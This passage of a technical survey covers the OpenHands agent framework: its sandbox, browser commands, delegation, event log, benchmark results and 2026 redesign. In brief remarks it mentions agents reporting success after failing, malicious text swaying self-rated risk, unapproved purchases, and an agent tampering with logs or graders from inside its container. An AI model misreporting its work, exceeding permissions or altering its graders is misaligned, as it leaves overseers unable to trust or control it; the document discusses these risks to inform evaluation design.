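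4. The server begins to accept actions and return observations.

Each benchmark needs its own software. A SWE-bench repair task, for example, requires particular versions of Python and the project's libraries, and with the wrong versions the tests may fail for reasons unrelated to the repair. OpenHands can run its server inside the benchmark's own image, so the agent can use the same actions on every benchmark and run tests with the intended software. If OpenHands offered only one standard system, someone would have to install the right software for every task or write a special connection for each benchmark. Wang and colleagues credit the contributor Mingzhang Zheng with building a sandbox that works with any image to make SWE-bench runs more stable.

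Building images takes time, so OpenHands labels each one with a hash, a value calculated from the server's source code and the build instructions. If an image with the same hash already exists, OpenHands reuses it. The same hash probably doesn't always mean the same contents, despite the claim in the documentation. If the instructions download the newest version of a package, two people who build the image a month apart could get different software under the same hash. An evaluator who wants to repeat a run exactly should keep the finished image as well as the instructions.

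### What the browser accepts and returns

The browser is Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. Playwright, a tool for controlling browsers from a program, operates it. The agent's commands come from BrowserGym, a library by the software company ServiceNow that gives each element on a page an identifier. The commands fall into a few groups:

- To use an element, the agent gives its identifier, as in WebArena. Besides clicking, it can type into a text field, choose from a list, press a key, drag one element onto another or upload a file.
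- To move around, the agent can open an address, go back or forward, or scroll.
- To manage tabs, it can open a new one, switch to another or close the current one.
- To act on a position, it gives coordinates in place of an identifier. This can help when the page's code does not identify the right element.
- To communicate, it can send the user a message. There is also a command that only waits, usually for a page to load.

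According to *WorkArena* (2024), the paper that OpenHands cites for BrowserGym, evaluators can restrict an agent to some of these commands or let it run any Python code, with all of Playwright's features available. This choice affects comparisons because two agents with the same model but different browser commands have different harnesses, even if both run in BrowserGym.

After each action, OpenHands receives the page's HTML and DOM tree, its accessibility tree, a screenshot and a list of open tabs. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) adds that every observation includes any error message from the last action. If the agent tries to click something unclickable, the run continues and the agent can read what went wrong.

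OpenHands' browsing agent uses only part of this. Wang and colleagues print one of its prompts, which contains the goal, 16 commands and the page's accessibility tree. None of the commands uses coordinates or manages tabs. The goal is to find "the ultimate answer to life" on a small test page, and the tree contains a button numbered 10 and labelled "Click me". The model responds with a sentence of reasoning and the command *click("10")*.

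The model may also give several commands at once, such as filling in a user name and password and then pressing the login button. This saves steps, but the agent receives no observation between commands, so the prompt tells it to combine them only when it needs no feedback from the page.

For WebArena, Wang and colleagues extended this prompt with an example of a short answer, because some of the benchmark's checks require an exact match. Without the example, an agent that found the right price might fail for giving it in a full sentence. The change is reasonable, but it means that the browsing agent's WebArena prompt differed slightly from the one an ordinary user would get.

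### AgentSkills

SWE-agent had shown that file viewers and editors designed for a model could raise its success rate. OpenHands supplies similar tools as Python functions in a library called AgentSkills, which loads automatically into the interactive Python session. The library includes *open_file* and *edit_file*, which resemble SWE-agent's commands, and functions that read text from PDFs and images. Any agent that can run a Python cell can call these functions, and a contributor can add one without creating a new type of action.

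Wang and colleagues admit a tool only if a model could not readily write the code itself or if the tool has to call another model, for instance to turn speech into text. A tool for replacing certain lines in a file meets the first condition, but one for reading a CSV file does not, because models can already write that code with pandas, a common Python library. This rule keeps the set of tools small, so the agent has fewer instructions to read.

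However, the first condition depends on the model. A tool that helps one model may be unnecessary for a later one, and the library has to support agents built on many models. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that, even with the tools, their agents still had great difficulty editing long files.

### Handing over a subtask

CodeActAgent can use the delegate action to hand a web lookup to the browsing agent, which has more suitable commands and instructions. The action contains the other agent's name and its inputs, usually including a description of the task. In OpenHands, the controller then does the following:

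1. It creates the second agent, using the first agent's model unless the settings specify another.
2. It gives the second agent a new state that starts at the next event in the stream. The second agent therefore cannot read what happened before.
3. It writes a message that begins with "TASK:" and contains the description.
4. It passes every new event to the second agent until that agent finishes or fails. The first agent takes no steps during this time.
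5. It writes an observation with the second agent's outputs, or one reporting an error, and the first agent continues.

In this version, an agent that delegates a subtask waits for the result. The delegate can hand part of its work to another agent, but only the last agent in the chain is working. *Agent delegation*, OpenHands' documentation for a later version, describes several agents working in parallel.

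The first agent receives the delegate's result but not the steps behind it. The discussion in OpenDevin's *Refactor agent delegation and tweak micro agents* shows that the developers at first copied the delegate's history into the first agent's, so that the first agent could see what the delegate had done. The developer who wrote the change later reversed it because unfamiliar commands confused the first agent. After that, an agent that delegated work finished its test tasks in fewer turns, but the developer warned that this "might be pure luck", and a few test runs are weak evidence for either design.

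There is also a good argument for sharing more. The same developer had asked whether the first agent should trust a delegate's conclusion, especially one from a cheaper model. An agent that receives only "the answer is 50" cannot tell a careful lookup from a guess, and agents often report success when they have failed.

Delegates can also lack information they need. In one test, an agent assigned to verify an edit tried to read good.txt, which did not exist. The developer noted that the verifier could see only the files after the edit, and suggested giving it a list of the changes.

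### A worked event log

The following invented log uses the earlier example of a program that wrongly charges shipping on an order of exactly 50 euros. It omits minor events, such as changes between "running" and "finished". Each agent reads and writes events through its controller, and the user interface can display every event.

| No. | Event | Written by | Read by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Message: fix shipping.py so that an order of exactly 50 euros ships free, check the rule on the shop's policy page (address included) and run the tests | User | General agent |
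| 2 | Python cell: `open_file("shipping.py")` | General agent | Runtime |
| 3 | Observation: the file, with `if total > 50:` on line 12 | Runtime | General agent |
| 4 | Python cell: `edit_file(12, 12, "if total >= 50:")` | General agent | Runtime |
| 5 | Observation: the file with the new line 12 | Runtime | General agent |
| 6 | Delegate to the browsing agent: find out from the policy page (address included) whether an order of exactly 50 euros ships free | General agent | General agent's controller |
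| 7 | Message: "TASK:" and the description from event 6 | General agent's controller | Browsing agent |
| 8 | Browser action: `goto`, with the page's address | Browsing agent | Runtime |
| 9 | Observation: the page's accessibility tree, screenshot and open tabs | Runtime | Browsing agent |
| 10 | Finish, with the output "Yes, from 50 euros" | Browsing agent | Browsing agent's controller |
| 11 | Observation: the browsing agent finished with "Yes, from 50 euros" | General agent's controller | General agent |
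| 12 | Shell command: `pytest` | General agent | Runtime |
| 13 | Observation: all tests passed | Runtime | General agent |
| 14 | Finish | General agent | General agent's controller |

The general agent has to repeat the page's address in event 6 because the browsing agent's history begins with event 7. The general agent never reads events 7 to 10, so if the policy page also excluded furniture from the offer, the general agent would learn this only if the browsing agent mentioned it.

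The controller labels event 7 as coming from the user, although the general agent wrote the description. A researcher counting how often people intervened would have to exclude such messages.

### What a shared log makes possible

A user can interrupt an agent at any moment because the interface writes to the stream that the agent reads. In the later controller code, however, a message that arrives during a delegation goes only to the delegate. If the user wrote "the limit should be 60 euros" between events 8 and 9, the browsing agent would receive the correction, but the general agent, which edits the code, would not unless the browsing agent passed it on.

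OpenHands also has a confirmation mode, in which the agent waits for the user's approval before it runs a shell command or a Python cell. In that version, browser actions do not need approval, so an agent could still place an order on a website without permission.

The log also lets developers replay an attempt. The controller takes each action from a recording instead of calling the model, and the runtime carries it out again. Developers can use this to look for faults in the sandbox without paying for model calls. If a replayed command returns something new, the cause must be the sandbox, a website or chance, because the actions are the same. Replay cannot show what the model would have done after the new observation.

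Wang and colleagues use a related method to test OpenHands itself. Their tests replace the model with stored responses, each matched to an exact prompt, because running SWE-bench Lite with GPT-4o cost about $600, too much to repeat after every code change. In one test, the agent must correct the typos in a file called bad.txt, and the test compares the result with a correct copy.

Steps and spending are easier to track when all agents share a record. OpenHands counts steps for the whole task and for each agent's subtask. In the worked log, the general agent takes five steps and the browsing agent two, so the shared counter reaches seven. A delegate's model costs are also added to the task's total. An agent therefore cannot get around a limit on steps or spending by delegating, and an evaluator can compare total steps and spending between designs with and without delegation. The controller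 checks the spending limit before each step, so the last model call can still push the total slightly over it.

Each message a user sends through the interface raises the limit on how many steps the agent may take, but messages do not raise it in headless mode, which runs without the interface. Headless mode is therefore fairer for benchmarks, since an agent that receives more messages would otherwise get more steps.

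Finally, anyone can inspect an attempt after it ends. When it closes, the controller assembles a full history for evaluation scripts, including the delegates' events. A researcher could see from events 8 and 9 that the browsing agent opened the policy page, even though the general agent could not see this. If the history becomes too long for the model's context window, the controller cuts the agent's working copy roughly in half, but the events remain in the stream.

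The log still records only what passes through it. If a shell command starts a script that changes twenty files, the log contains the command and whatever the script printed, but not necessarily the changes, so a grader has to examine the sandbox as well.

### AutoGen and MetaGPT

AutoGen and MetaGPT, both from 2023, connected several agents before OpenHands did. Wang and colleagues describe AutoGen as a framework for building systems around conversations between agents, and say that MetaGPT emphasizes standard operating procedures. In OpenHands, an agent decides during the task whether to delegate to another agent, and any delegated work appears in the same log as the shell commands and browser actions.

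The paper also compares twelve frameworks on nine features, including a sandbox, a browser, cooperation between agents and a system for evaluating agents. According to its table, OpenHands has all nine, AutoGen has seven and MetaGPT has five. AutoGen lacks only a graphical interface and automated tests of its agents. MetaGPT has such tests but lacks a graphical interface, a built-in sandbox, a way for people to step in during a task, and the evaluation system.

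The OpenHands team made this table and chose its columns, so OpenHands' perfect score is not very informative. The entries are also only yes or no, so they don't show how well each feature works. The table is more useful as evidence that AutoGen already offered most of the same parts, including a sandbox, a browser and cooperation between agents. The table has no column for a shared event stream, which was arguably a more distinctive part of OpenHands' design than any feature listed.

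## 2024: how agent designs compared on fifteen benchmarks

OpenHands can run its server inside other benchmarks' environments, so its developers could run one agent on a wide range of tests. Wang and colleagues report results on fifteen benchmarks with models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models have long since surpassed those scores, but the tables are still useful as a historical experiment. A few rows compare different harnesses with the same model, and others compare a strong and a weak model in the same harness.

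### The fifteen benchmarks

Seven benchmarks test software work:

- SWE-bench Lite asks the agent to repair reported problems in Python projects.
- HumanEvalFix supplies one short function with a bug in it, along with tests.
- BIRD asks for a database query, in the language SQL, that answers a question written in English.
- BioCoder removes a function from a bioinformatics project and asks the agent to write it.
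- ML-Bench asks the agent to run a machine-learning project from GitHub with particular settings, for instance to generate a picture of a girl riding a horse. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ML-Bench*, start the agent in a nearly empty container, so it has to install the software and download the data itself.
- Gorilla APIBench asks which call to a machine-learning library would do a job, such as turning speech into text.
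- ToolQA asks about data that a model is unlikely to have memorized. One question in Zhuang, Yu and colleagues' *ToolQA* (2023) is whether a certain flight from Los Angeles to Chicago was canceled or diverted.

WebArena and MiniWoB++ are the two web benchmarks. The other six test what Wang and colleagues call miscellaneous assistance:

- GAIA asks questions that take several steps and tools to answer. OpenHands uses 53 of the easiest ones.
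- GPQA contains graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine.
- AgentBench has eight environments, of which OpenHands uses the one for operating systems. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentBench*, ask an agent there to count the users whose home folder is in an unusual place, for example, or to make a set of files read-only.
- MINT gives math and coding problems, with up to five turns and two chances to submit a solution.
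- Entity Deduction Arena is a game of twenty questions about things and celebrities.
- ProofWriter asks for logical conclusions that take five steps of deduction.

GPT-4o is the only model with a result on all fifteen:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Success with GPT-4o (%) | Average cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | 22.0 | 1.72 |
| HumanEvalFix (Python) | 164 | 79.3 | 0.14 |
| BIRD | 300 | 47.3 | 0.11 |
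| BioCoder (Python) | 157 | 27.5 | 0.13 |
| ML-Bench | 68 | 76.5 | 0.25 |
| Gorilla APIBench | 1,775 | 36.4 | 0.04 |
| ToolQA (easy questions) | 800 | 47.2 | 0.91 |
| WebArena | 812 | 14.5 | – |
| MiniWoB++ | 125 | 39.8 | – |
| GAIA (level 1) | 53 | 32.1 | 0.05 |
| GPQA (diamond set) | 198 | 53.1 | 0.05 |
| AgentBench (operating system) | 144 | 57.6 | 0.09 |
| MINT (math) | 225 | 77.3 | 0.07 |
| MINT (code) | 136 | 50.0 | 0.09 |
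| Entity Deduction Arena | 200 | 38.0 | – |
| ProofWriter | 600 | 78.8 | – |

The GAIA result comes from GPTSwarm, a separate agent design that arranges its operations as a graph. All the other results come from CodeActAgent, OpenHands' general agent, which handed the web tasks to the browsing agent. CodeActAgent changed during the project. The SWE-bench and web results are from version 1.8, and most of the others are from version 1.5.

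### One agent in three groups

The paper's main claim is that the same general agent was competitive in all three groups without changes to its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the task. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, version 1.8 resolved 26.0% of SWE-bench Lite, completed 15.3% of WebArena and answered 52.0% of GPQA's diamond set correctly. It cost an average of $1.10 per repair task and 6.5 cents per science question. The paper gives no cost for the general agent on WebArena, but the browsing agent alone cost 10 cents per task.

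The general agent's prompt was unchanged, as claimed, but on WebArena it handed the browsing to the browsing agent. That agent had its own commands and instructions, including an example of a short answer that Wang and colleagues added for this benchmark. The WebArena score therefore shows that the general agent could hand over a web task with its usual prompt, but it is little evidence of how well the agent would have browsed a website itself with that prompt.

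Whether OpenHands counts as "competitive" also depends on which systems it is compared with. Wang and colleagues compared it only with reproducible open-source systems without prompts hand-tuned to the benchmark's content. On SWE-bench Lite, OpenHands was within about a percentage point of the three best of these. Closed commercial systems did much better, and the best one listed by Xia and colleagues resolved 43.0% of issues.

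On WebArena, the best system in the comparison completed 20.2% of tasks, nearly 5 points more than OpenHands. That gap is about 2.6 standard errors, so OpenHands probably performed worse. But the best system had an advantage because it could retry a task after another model judged that the first attempt had failed. OpenHands' score was close to the 14.4% that WebArena's original agent achieved.

The GPQA comparison changes both the model and the harness. The result looks the most impressive of the three because it is 13 points above the 38.8% that GPT-4 scored without an agent. However, the paper has no score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o answering the questions without tools, and either might have done as well alone. Tools did not guarantee an improvement, since GPT-4 still scored 38.8% on this set when given a search engine.

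### Comparisons that hold the model fixed

Most rows in the OpenHands tables have the same problem as GPQA. This is serious because scores often vary more between models than between harnesses. In *ShellBench* (2026), a much later test of everyday tasks, the median spread was 47.9 points across models and 8.3 across harnesses. The informative rows are therefore the few in which two harnesses ran the same model, or nearly the same one.

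SWE-bench Lite has the most of these. The OpenHands paper lists Agentless, the system with a fixed sequence of steps, at 27.3% with GPT-4o, against 22.0% for OpenHands. The standard error of this 5.3-point gap is about 3.5 points, so the gap is roughly 1.5 standard errors. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The later version of the Agentless paper by Xia and colleagues adds results for other systems, including Moatless Tools, an open-source agent built around searching for the relevant code. The table combines the two papers, with the average cost in brackets:

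| System | GPT-4o (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agentless, later version | 32.0 ($0.70) | – |
| Agentless, earlier version | 27.3 | – |
| Moatless Tools | 24.7 ($0.14) | 26.7 ($0.17) |
| OpenHands | 22.0 ($1.72) | 26.0 ($1.10) |
| SWE-agent | 18.3 ($2.53) | 23.0 ($1.62) |

The later version of Agentless leads OpenHands by 10 points, or 2.8 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. Some of the lead probably comes from Agentless choosing among 40 candidate patches for each issue, while OpenHands made a single attempt.

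Agentless was cheaper than OpenHands even with all those candidates, probably because it mostly sends short, separate prompts instead of a growing history. According to Xia and colleagues, SWE-agent with GPT-4o used about 498,000 tokens per issue, compared with about 78,000 for Agentless.

The three systems that let the model choose its steps rank in the same order with both models, but no gap is large enough to be convincing on its own. With Claude, Moatless Tools matched OpenHands at less than a sixth of the cost. In Xia and colleagues' data, Moatless patches edited every file that the developer had edited in 78.7% of tasks, compared with 67.3% for OpenHands patches. Since the two resolved about the same number of issues, OpenHands probably lost more tasks than Moatless by looking in the wrong place and fewer by writing a bad repair in the right one. Matching the developer's files is only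 a rough measure, because a correct repair can be in a different file.

Published figures for the same system do not always agree. Xia and colleagues list OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 26.7% and $1.14, while the OpenHands paper lists it at 26.0% and $1.10. The OpenHands paper also gives the same version of its agent two scores with GPT-4o-mini on SWE-bench Lite, 6.3% in the summary table and 7.0% in the detailed one. Each difference in score amounts to two tasks out of 300. These differences change no conclusion here, but some systems in the paper's ranking are separated by two tasks or fewer.

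The OpenHands paper lists SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo at $1.67 per task, slightly less than OpenHands with GPT-4o, but Yang and colleagues averaged only over the issues that SWE-agent resolved, and its failures cost more. On the full benchmark, successful attempts had a median cost of $1.21, while unsuccessful ones averaged $2.52. Xia and colleagues list the same 18.0% result at $2.51, presumably the average over all attempts.

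OpenHands had its best result against another harness on ML-Bench. Tang and colleagues ran three harnesses with the same version of GPT-4 on 68 tasks. OpenHands solved 40 (58.8%), SWE-agent 29 (42.6%) and AutoGen 6 (8.8%). OpenHands' lead over AutoGen is far larger than chance would explain. Its 16-point lead over SWE-agent is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. OpenHands also cost less per solved task than SWE-agent ($1.22 against $1.91).

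OpenHands may have led on ML-Bench because its lasting shell and Python sessions suit the benchmark's tasks, which mostly require installing packages, fetching data and running things. SWE-agent's commands are for finding and editing code in a project that is already installed. The test was not independent, though, because Xiangru Tang and Yanjun Shao, who co-wrote the ML-Bench paper, also worked on OpenHands and added the benchmark to it. *ML-Dev-Bench* (2025) provides some later support. It tested three agents on 30 machine-learning tasks, and OpenHands with Claude Sonnet did best, ahead of AIDE and of ReAct, a simple harness in which the model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls.

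The ML-Bench comparison with Aider, another coding tool, is less reliable. With GPT-4o, the table gives OpenHands 76.5% and Aider 64.4%. But Aider's row lists 47 solved tasks, which is 64.4% of 73 tasks, not 68, so the two tools may have attempted different sets of tasks.

On HumanEvalFix, SWE-agent fixed 87.7% of the Python bugs with GPT-4 Turbo, and OpenHands fixed 79.3% with GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues point out that SWE-agent's prompt included a complete example of a successful repair, taken from the test set, while OpenHands had no example. The objection is fair, but nobody measured how much the example helped on this benchmark. Removing the example lowered SWE-agent's score on SWE-bench Lite by only 1.7 points, which suggests that it might not explain the whole 8-point gap on HumanEvalFix. But an example may help more with short bugs than with long repairs, so the HumanEvalFix results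 don't establish which harness was better.

### The general agent with a weaker model

OpenHands looks much worse with GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model. On six benchmarks, the paper lists GPT-3.5 both in OpenHands and with some simpler method:

| Benchmark | Simpler method, GPT-3.5 (%) | OpenHands, GPT-3.5 (%) | OpenHands, GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolQA | 36.8 | 2.3 | 47.2 |
| AgentBench | 32.6 | 11.8 | 57.6 |
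| Gorilla APIBench | 29.7 | 21.6 | 36.4 |
| GPQA | 29.6 | 27.9 | 53.1 |
| Entity Deduction Arena | 27.0 | 24.0 | 38.0 |
| ML-Bench | 11.0 | 13.2 | 76.5 |

The first three losses are far too large to be due to chance, and the last three differences are small enough to ignore. On ToolQA, GPT-3.5 in OpenHands did worse than GPT-3.5 with no tools, which answered 5.6% of questions correctly.

ML-Bench shows that a sandbox can help one model far more than another. Its simpler method gives the model relevant documentation and asks for a script, which the testers run in an environment they have already prepared. Moving from this method to OpenHands raised GPT-4's score from 22.1% to 58.8%, although the agent then had to prepare the environment itself. GPT-3.5 gained about 2 points from the same change.

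One possible explanation is that acting through code requires a strong model. Wang and colleagues' CodeAct experiments give this some support, since the advantage of code over fixed tool calls tended to grow with the model's ability. Yet GPT-3.5 was one of the models that gained most. Its June 2023 version solved 51.2% of their harder tasks with code, 26.8% with JSON and 20.7% with set phrases, so it could act through code when the prompt was short and the tools were few.

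The AgentBench result supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues also had the model write shell commands, so both harnesses in that row used code, but GPT-3.5 still scored 21 points lower in OpenHands than in theirs. Something else about the harness or the test must explain the difference.

Worked examples are one possible explanation. AgentBench's operating-system tasks come with an official demonstration, according to *UProp* (2025), which reused them. For the ToolQA baseline, Zhuang and colleagues gave ReAct eight demonstrations and 13 purpose-built tools, such as one for loading a table and another for filtering it. The OpenHands table wrongly labels this baseline "0-shot", meaning without examples. A weak model probably needs such help more than a strong one.

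A general harness also leaves more for the model to decide, including when it has finished, and an agent that stops early will fail in any action format. Tang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 agents on ML-Bench often ignored the instruction to save their solution in a particular file, or gave up as soon as they entered the sandbox. They saw this less often with stronger models.

The version of the model may matter too. A company can release several versions, or snapshots, under one name. In all three of the clear losses, OpenHands used the January 2024 snapshot of GPT-3.5, while the simpler methods used snapshots from 2023. In the CodeAct experiments, success with code fell from 51.2% to 29.3% when the November 2023 snapshot replaced the June 2023 one, with the same harness and tasks. That drop is as large as the whole gap on AgentBench.

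The newer snapshot is unlikely to be the full explanation, because OpenHands also did badly with the June 2023 version, fixing 20.1% of the bugs in HumanEvalFix and solving 5.2% of MINT's coding problems. StarCoder2-15B, a small open model, fixed 48.6% of the HumanEvalFix bugs from a single prompt. The evidence better supports the explanation that the harness was too demanding for GPT-3.5 than that the model was generally weak at writing code. A proper test would run one snapshot in both harnesses with the same examples.

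OpenHands did not always beat a simpler agent, even when it used a stronger model. On MINT's coding problems, it scored 50.0% with GPT-4o, while the benchmark's own simple agent scored 59.6% with the older GPT-4. That gap is 1.6 standard errors and could be chance, but it gives no sign that the general harness helped with coding. On the math problems, OpenHands led by 77.3% to 65.8%.

### What delegation cost

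None of the fifteen benchmarks was designed to test cooperation between agents. The only measurement of it comes from giving the web tasks directly to the browsing agent and, in separate runs, to the general agent, which delegated them to the browsing agent.

| Benchmark and model | Browsing agent alone (%) | Through the general agent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena, GPT-4o-mini | 8.5 | 8.3 |
| WebArena, GPT-4o | 14.8 | 14.5 |
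| WebArena, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15.5 | 15.3 |
| MiniWoB++, GPT-4o | 40.8 | 39.8 |

Delegation lowered the WebArena score by 0.2 to 0.3 points, or about two tasks out of 812. The score fell in all four comparisons, so delegation may do slight harm, for instance when the general agent rewords a request or an answer. But each difference is well within the range of chance. The paper also omits the dollar cost of the delegated runs, which needed extra model calls.

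This delegation was easy because the general agent handed the whole task to one specialist. It did not have to split the work, decide which part to hand over or combine the result with its own work. The tables also include no run in which the general agent used the browser itself, so they provide no comparison between handing web tasks to a specialist and having one agent do everything.

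## 2025 and 2026: a rebuilt event log and an optional sandbox

Within 18 months, OpenHands had more than 64,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity, and hundreds of contributors. Its developers had written the original code for quick experiments, and it was poorly suited to this growth. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) explains how the team replaced the old architecture, V0, with a new one, V1. The core of V1 is a software development kit (SDK), a library that other programs can use to run agents.

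### Problems with the first design

In V0, the agent's loop ran in one process and its tools ran in another, inside a Docker container. Either could crash while the other kept running. If the sandbox stopped, the agent might continue with a record of files and programs that no longer existed, corrupting the session. On shared servers, one user's agent could also crash other users' agents, for instance by visiting many web pages and using up the available resources with oversized screenshots.

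The settings, which had grown to more than 140 fields across 15 classes and 2,800 lines of code, also caused trouble. The command line, the web interface, the GitHub app and the hosted service each had its own rules about which setting took priority, and some of them changed the values, so two runs with identical settings could behave slightly differently. This complicates matched comparisons of harnesses, which depend on the same settings producing the same harness.

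Many users also wanted to run OpenHands directly on their own computers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools, is designed for agents that can reach local files, credentials and code editors. V0 was built to run every tool in a container, so the team had to write second versions of its tools and MCP code for local use. These gradually diverged from the sandboxed versions.

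Contributors also kept adding benchmarks to the application's codebase, and the benchmarks often required software that conflicted with the application's dependencies.

### One log and one changing state

In V1, a developer sets up the agent, its tools and its model connection once, and they stay fixed. Everything that changes during a task is kept in a single object, the conversation state. It contains a few fields that the program can overwrite, such as whether the agent is running and how much it has spent, and an event log that the program can only add to.

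In this approach, called event sourcing, a program stores each change as an event rather than overwriting old information. It works out the current state from the whole list of events, much as a bank can calculate a balance from a list of payments. Wang and colleagues rejected a conventional database because it would have tied the SDK to one storage system and made it harder to replay a conversation offline.

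Nothing can alter an event after V1 has recorded it. V1 sends messages, tool calls and observations to the model, and uses other events, such as a user pausing the agent, only for its own bookkeeping. It saves each event in a separate small file and keeps the fields that can change in another, so it can record a new step without rewriting the history.

If the program crashes, V1 recovers in four steps:

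1. It loads the file with the overwritable fields.
2. It reads the saved events in order and rebuilds the log.
3. It looks for an action that has no matching observation.
4. It continues from the last event it had processed.

V0's developers also used the word "replay", but they meant running recorded actions again to look for faults in the sandbox. V1's crash recovery only reads the record, so it restores the information the agent had but not files lost with a container.

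An action without an observation is a harder case. Suppose the agent repairing the shipping program crashes just after sending its edit. The log contains the edit but no result, so the file may or may not have changed. The agent can open the file to check. If the action was an order on a shopping website, though, repeating it could buy the item twice.

### Shortening what the model sees

Long tasks still produce more history than fits in the context window. V0 handled this by cutting the agent's working copy of the history roughly in half. V1 uses a condenser, which replaces older events with a summary, written by a model by default, and records the replacement as a new event. Before each model call, the agent applies the recorded replacements, so the model receives the summary while all the original events remain in the log.

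In a conversation of 200 events, the condenser might summarize events 5 to 120. The model's input would then contain the first four events, the summary and the last 80 events. If the user changed the free-shipping limit in event 60 and the summary omitted the change, the model would keep using the old limit. An evaluator could tell from the log that the model no longer had the instruction, which is a different fault from ignoring it.

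The condenser can also save money, since shorter prompts cost less. Wang and colleagues cite a test by their own team in which the condenser cut the cost of model calls by up to half without making the agent perform worse.

### The same agent on a laptop or in a container

In V1, an agent works in a workspace. Every workspace offers the same basic operations, such as running a command or uploading a file. A local workspace runs them directly on the user's computer, while a remote one sends them to a server, which can run in a Docker container. A developer can move an agent from a laptop to a container by changing a few lines of code outside the agent's definition.

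When V1 uses a container, it runs the agent's whole loop inside, next to the tools, unlike V0. V1 sends a description of the agent to a server in the container, which runs the loop and sends each event back to the user's program as it happens. The model usually runs elsewhere, so the server still has to send requests to the company that supplies it.

The same agent code can produce different results on a laptop and in a container, because the two can have different software installed, so an evaluator has to report which workspace the agent used.

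### Error rates and the cost of the log

For 15 days, the team ran V0 and V1 side by side for real users and counted the errors in the logs of failed conversations, excluding errors from model providers, such as rate-limit errors. The remaining errors, which they attribute to OpenHands itself, occurred at a rate of 78.0 per 1,000 conversations in V0 and 30.0 in V1.

Most of V0's errors came from the connection between its two processes. Failed authentication caused 43.0 errors per 1,000 conversations, sandboxes that were not ready in time caused 18.8, and lost connections and timeouts caused 3.1. V1 had no errors of these kinds, since its agent and tools run together. Nearly all of V1's errors came from faults in the SDK's code, at 29.7 per 1,000. Most of these came from a bug in the condenser that appeared when a model provider introduced new message-history rules for models that reason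 at length before answering. The team has since fixed the bug, so the current rate is probably lower, but they give no later measurement.

The developers took these measurements on their own product. They do not report how many conversations each version handled or how they divided users between the two, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error. Error counts also don't measure task success, because an agent can finish a conversation without errors and still get the task wrong. The disappearance of connection errors is convincing because V1 removed the connection that caused them. But the team may not have needed a redesign to get most of the improvement, since more than half of V0's errors were authentication failures, which a smaller repair might have fixed.

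Wang and colleagues also timed the event log by running V1's normal storage code on 39,870 events from 433 conversations on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 SWE-bench tasks. The median event took 0.20 milliseconds to write. For the longest conversation, with 358 events, rebuilding the state took 18.9 milliseconds, and full crash recovery, including the search for unfinished actions, took 32.1 milliseconds. The paper's summary gives crash recovery as under 20 milliseconds, which is right for the typical conversation but not for the longest one.

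Both figures are tiny compared with a model call, which typically takes 1 to 30 seconds. The largest conversation needed only 3.4 megabytes of storage. The test used local files, however, so a log on a distant server would be slower. The recovery times also leave out the time to start a new container.

### Should the sandbox be optional?

Wang and colleagues considered either requiring a container for every agent, as V0 did, or dropping containers entirely. They compromised by making isolation optional. By default, the agent runs on the user's own machine with no sandbox.

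This is convenient for someone working on their own project, because the agent can immediately use the files, credentials and tools already there. Many people seem to prefer it. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 80 people, of whom 68 used AI coding agents, and fewer than 40% of those users ran their agents in a sandbox. Respondents complained about setting up their tools and logins again, and about difficulty sharing files with the sandbox. The survey was informal, and Prasakis recruited people through professional contacts, a startup community and university forums, so the exact percentage is unreliable.

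Without a sandbox, an agent can damage anything its user can. V1 offers some protection by rating each tool call as low, medium, high or unknown risk, and it can ask for the user's approval before a risky one. The built-in rater is the same model that proposes the action. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are inconsistent and that malicious text can influence them. They may catch some honest mistakes, but they are a poor substitute for isolation when the model itself might go wrong.

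*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents one option between a container and no sandbox at all. The tool uses security features already in Linux to restrict a single command. It limits which files the command can read or change and which network addresses it can contact, and it can hold back file changes until the user accepts them. It adds about 5 milliseconds to each command and needs no administrator rights. It still relies on the host's kernel, and Wang and Zheng leave attacks on the kernel out of their threat model. That seems a sensible compromise for a developer whose main worry is an agent deleting the wrong folder.

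An evaluator benefits much less from the convenience of a local run. Each attempt needs a clean start, and the agent should not be able to read the evaluator's credentials. In *Sandboxing*, part of the documentation for the Inspect evaluation framework, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) recommends a dedicated environment for tools that run arbitrary code and for tasks that need separate files for each sample. V1's container workspace can meet these needs, but the evaluator has to choose it.

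### Where to put the harness

Evaluators also disagree with V1's design about whether the harness belongs inside the sandbox. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, so the sandbox runs only what the harness has explicitly started. V1's container workspace runs the harness inside, alongside the agent's commands.

OpenAI and Anthropic have moved towards the same separation as Inspect for their commercial tools. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* gives security, durability and scale as the reasons. Credentials stay out of the environment where model-written code runs, and losing a container no longer ends the task, because the harness can restore the agent's state in a new one. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* adds that an agent whose harness runs in the container cannot start reasoning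 until the container is ready. Anthropic's Managed Agents service keeps the harness, the sandbox and an append-only session log separate.

This closely resembles the design OpenHands had just abandoned. V0 also ran its agent outside the sandbox, and the connection between them produced most of its errors. But the OpenHands rollout tested only one implementation of this separation. V0 could not reliably recover when the agent or the sandbox failed, while OpenAI and Anthropic designed their systems assuming that a sandbox may disappear. Neither company's page gives error rates comparable to those from the OpenHands rollout, so it is unclear which arrangement fails less often in practice.

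The case for running the harness outside the container is stronger for evaluation, because an agent that gains full control of its container might change a log or grader stored there. V1 reduces this risk by sending events out as they occur, but the agent could still tamper with a harness inside the container. Keeping the harness, log and grader outside removes the most direct way to tamper with them.

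### Containers, hardened containers and small virtual machines

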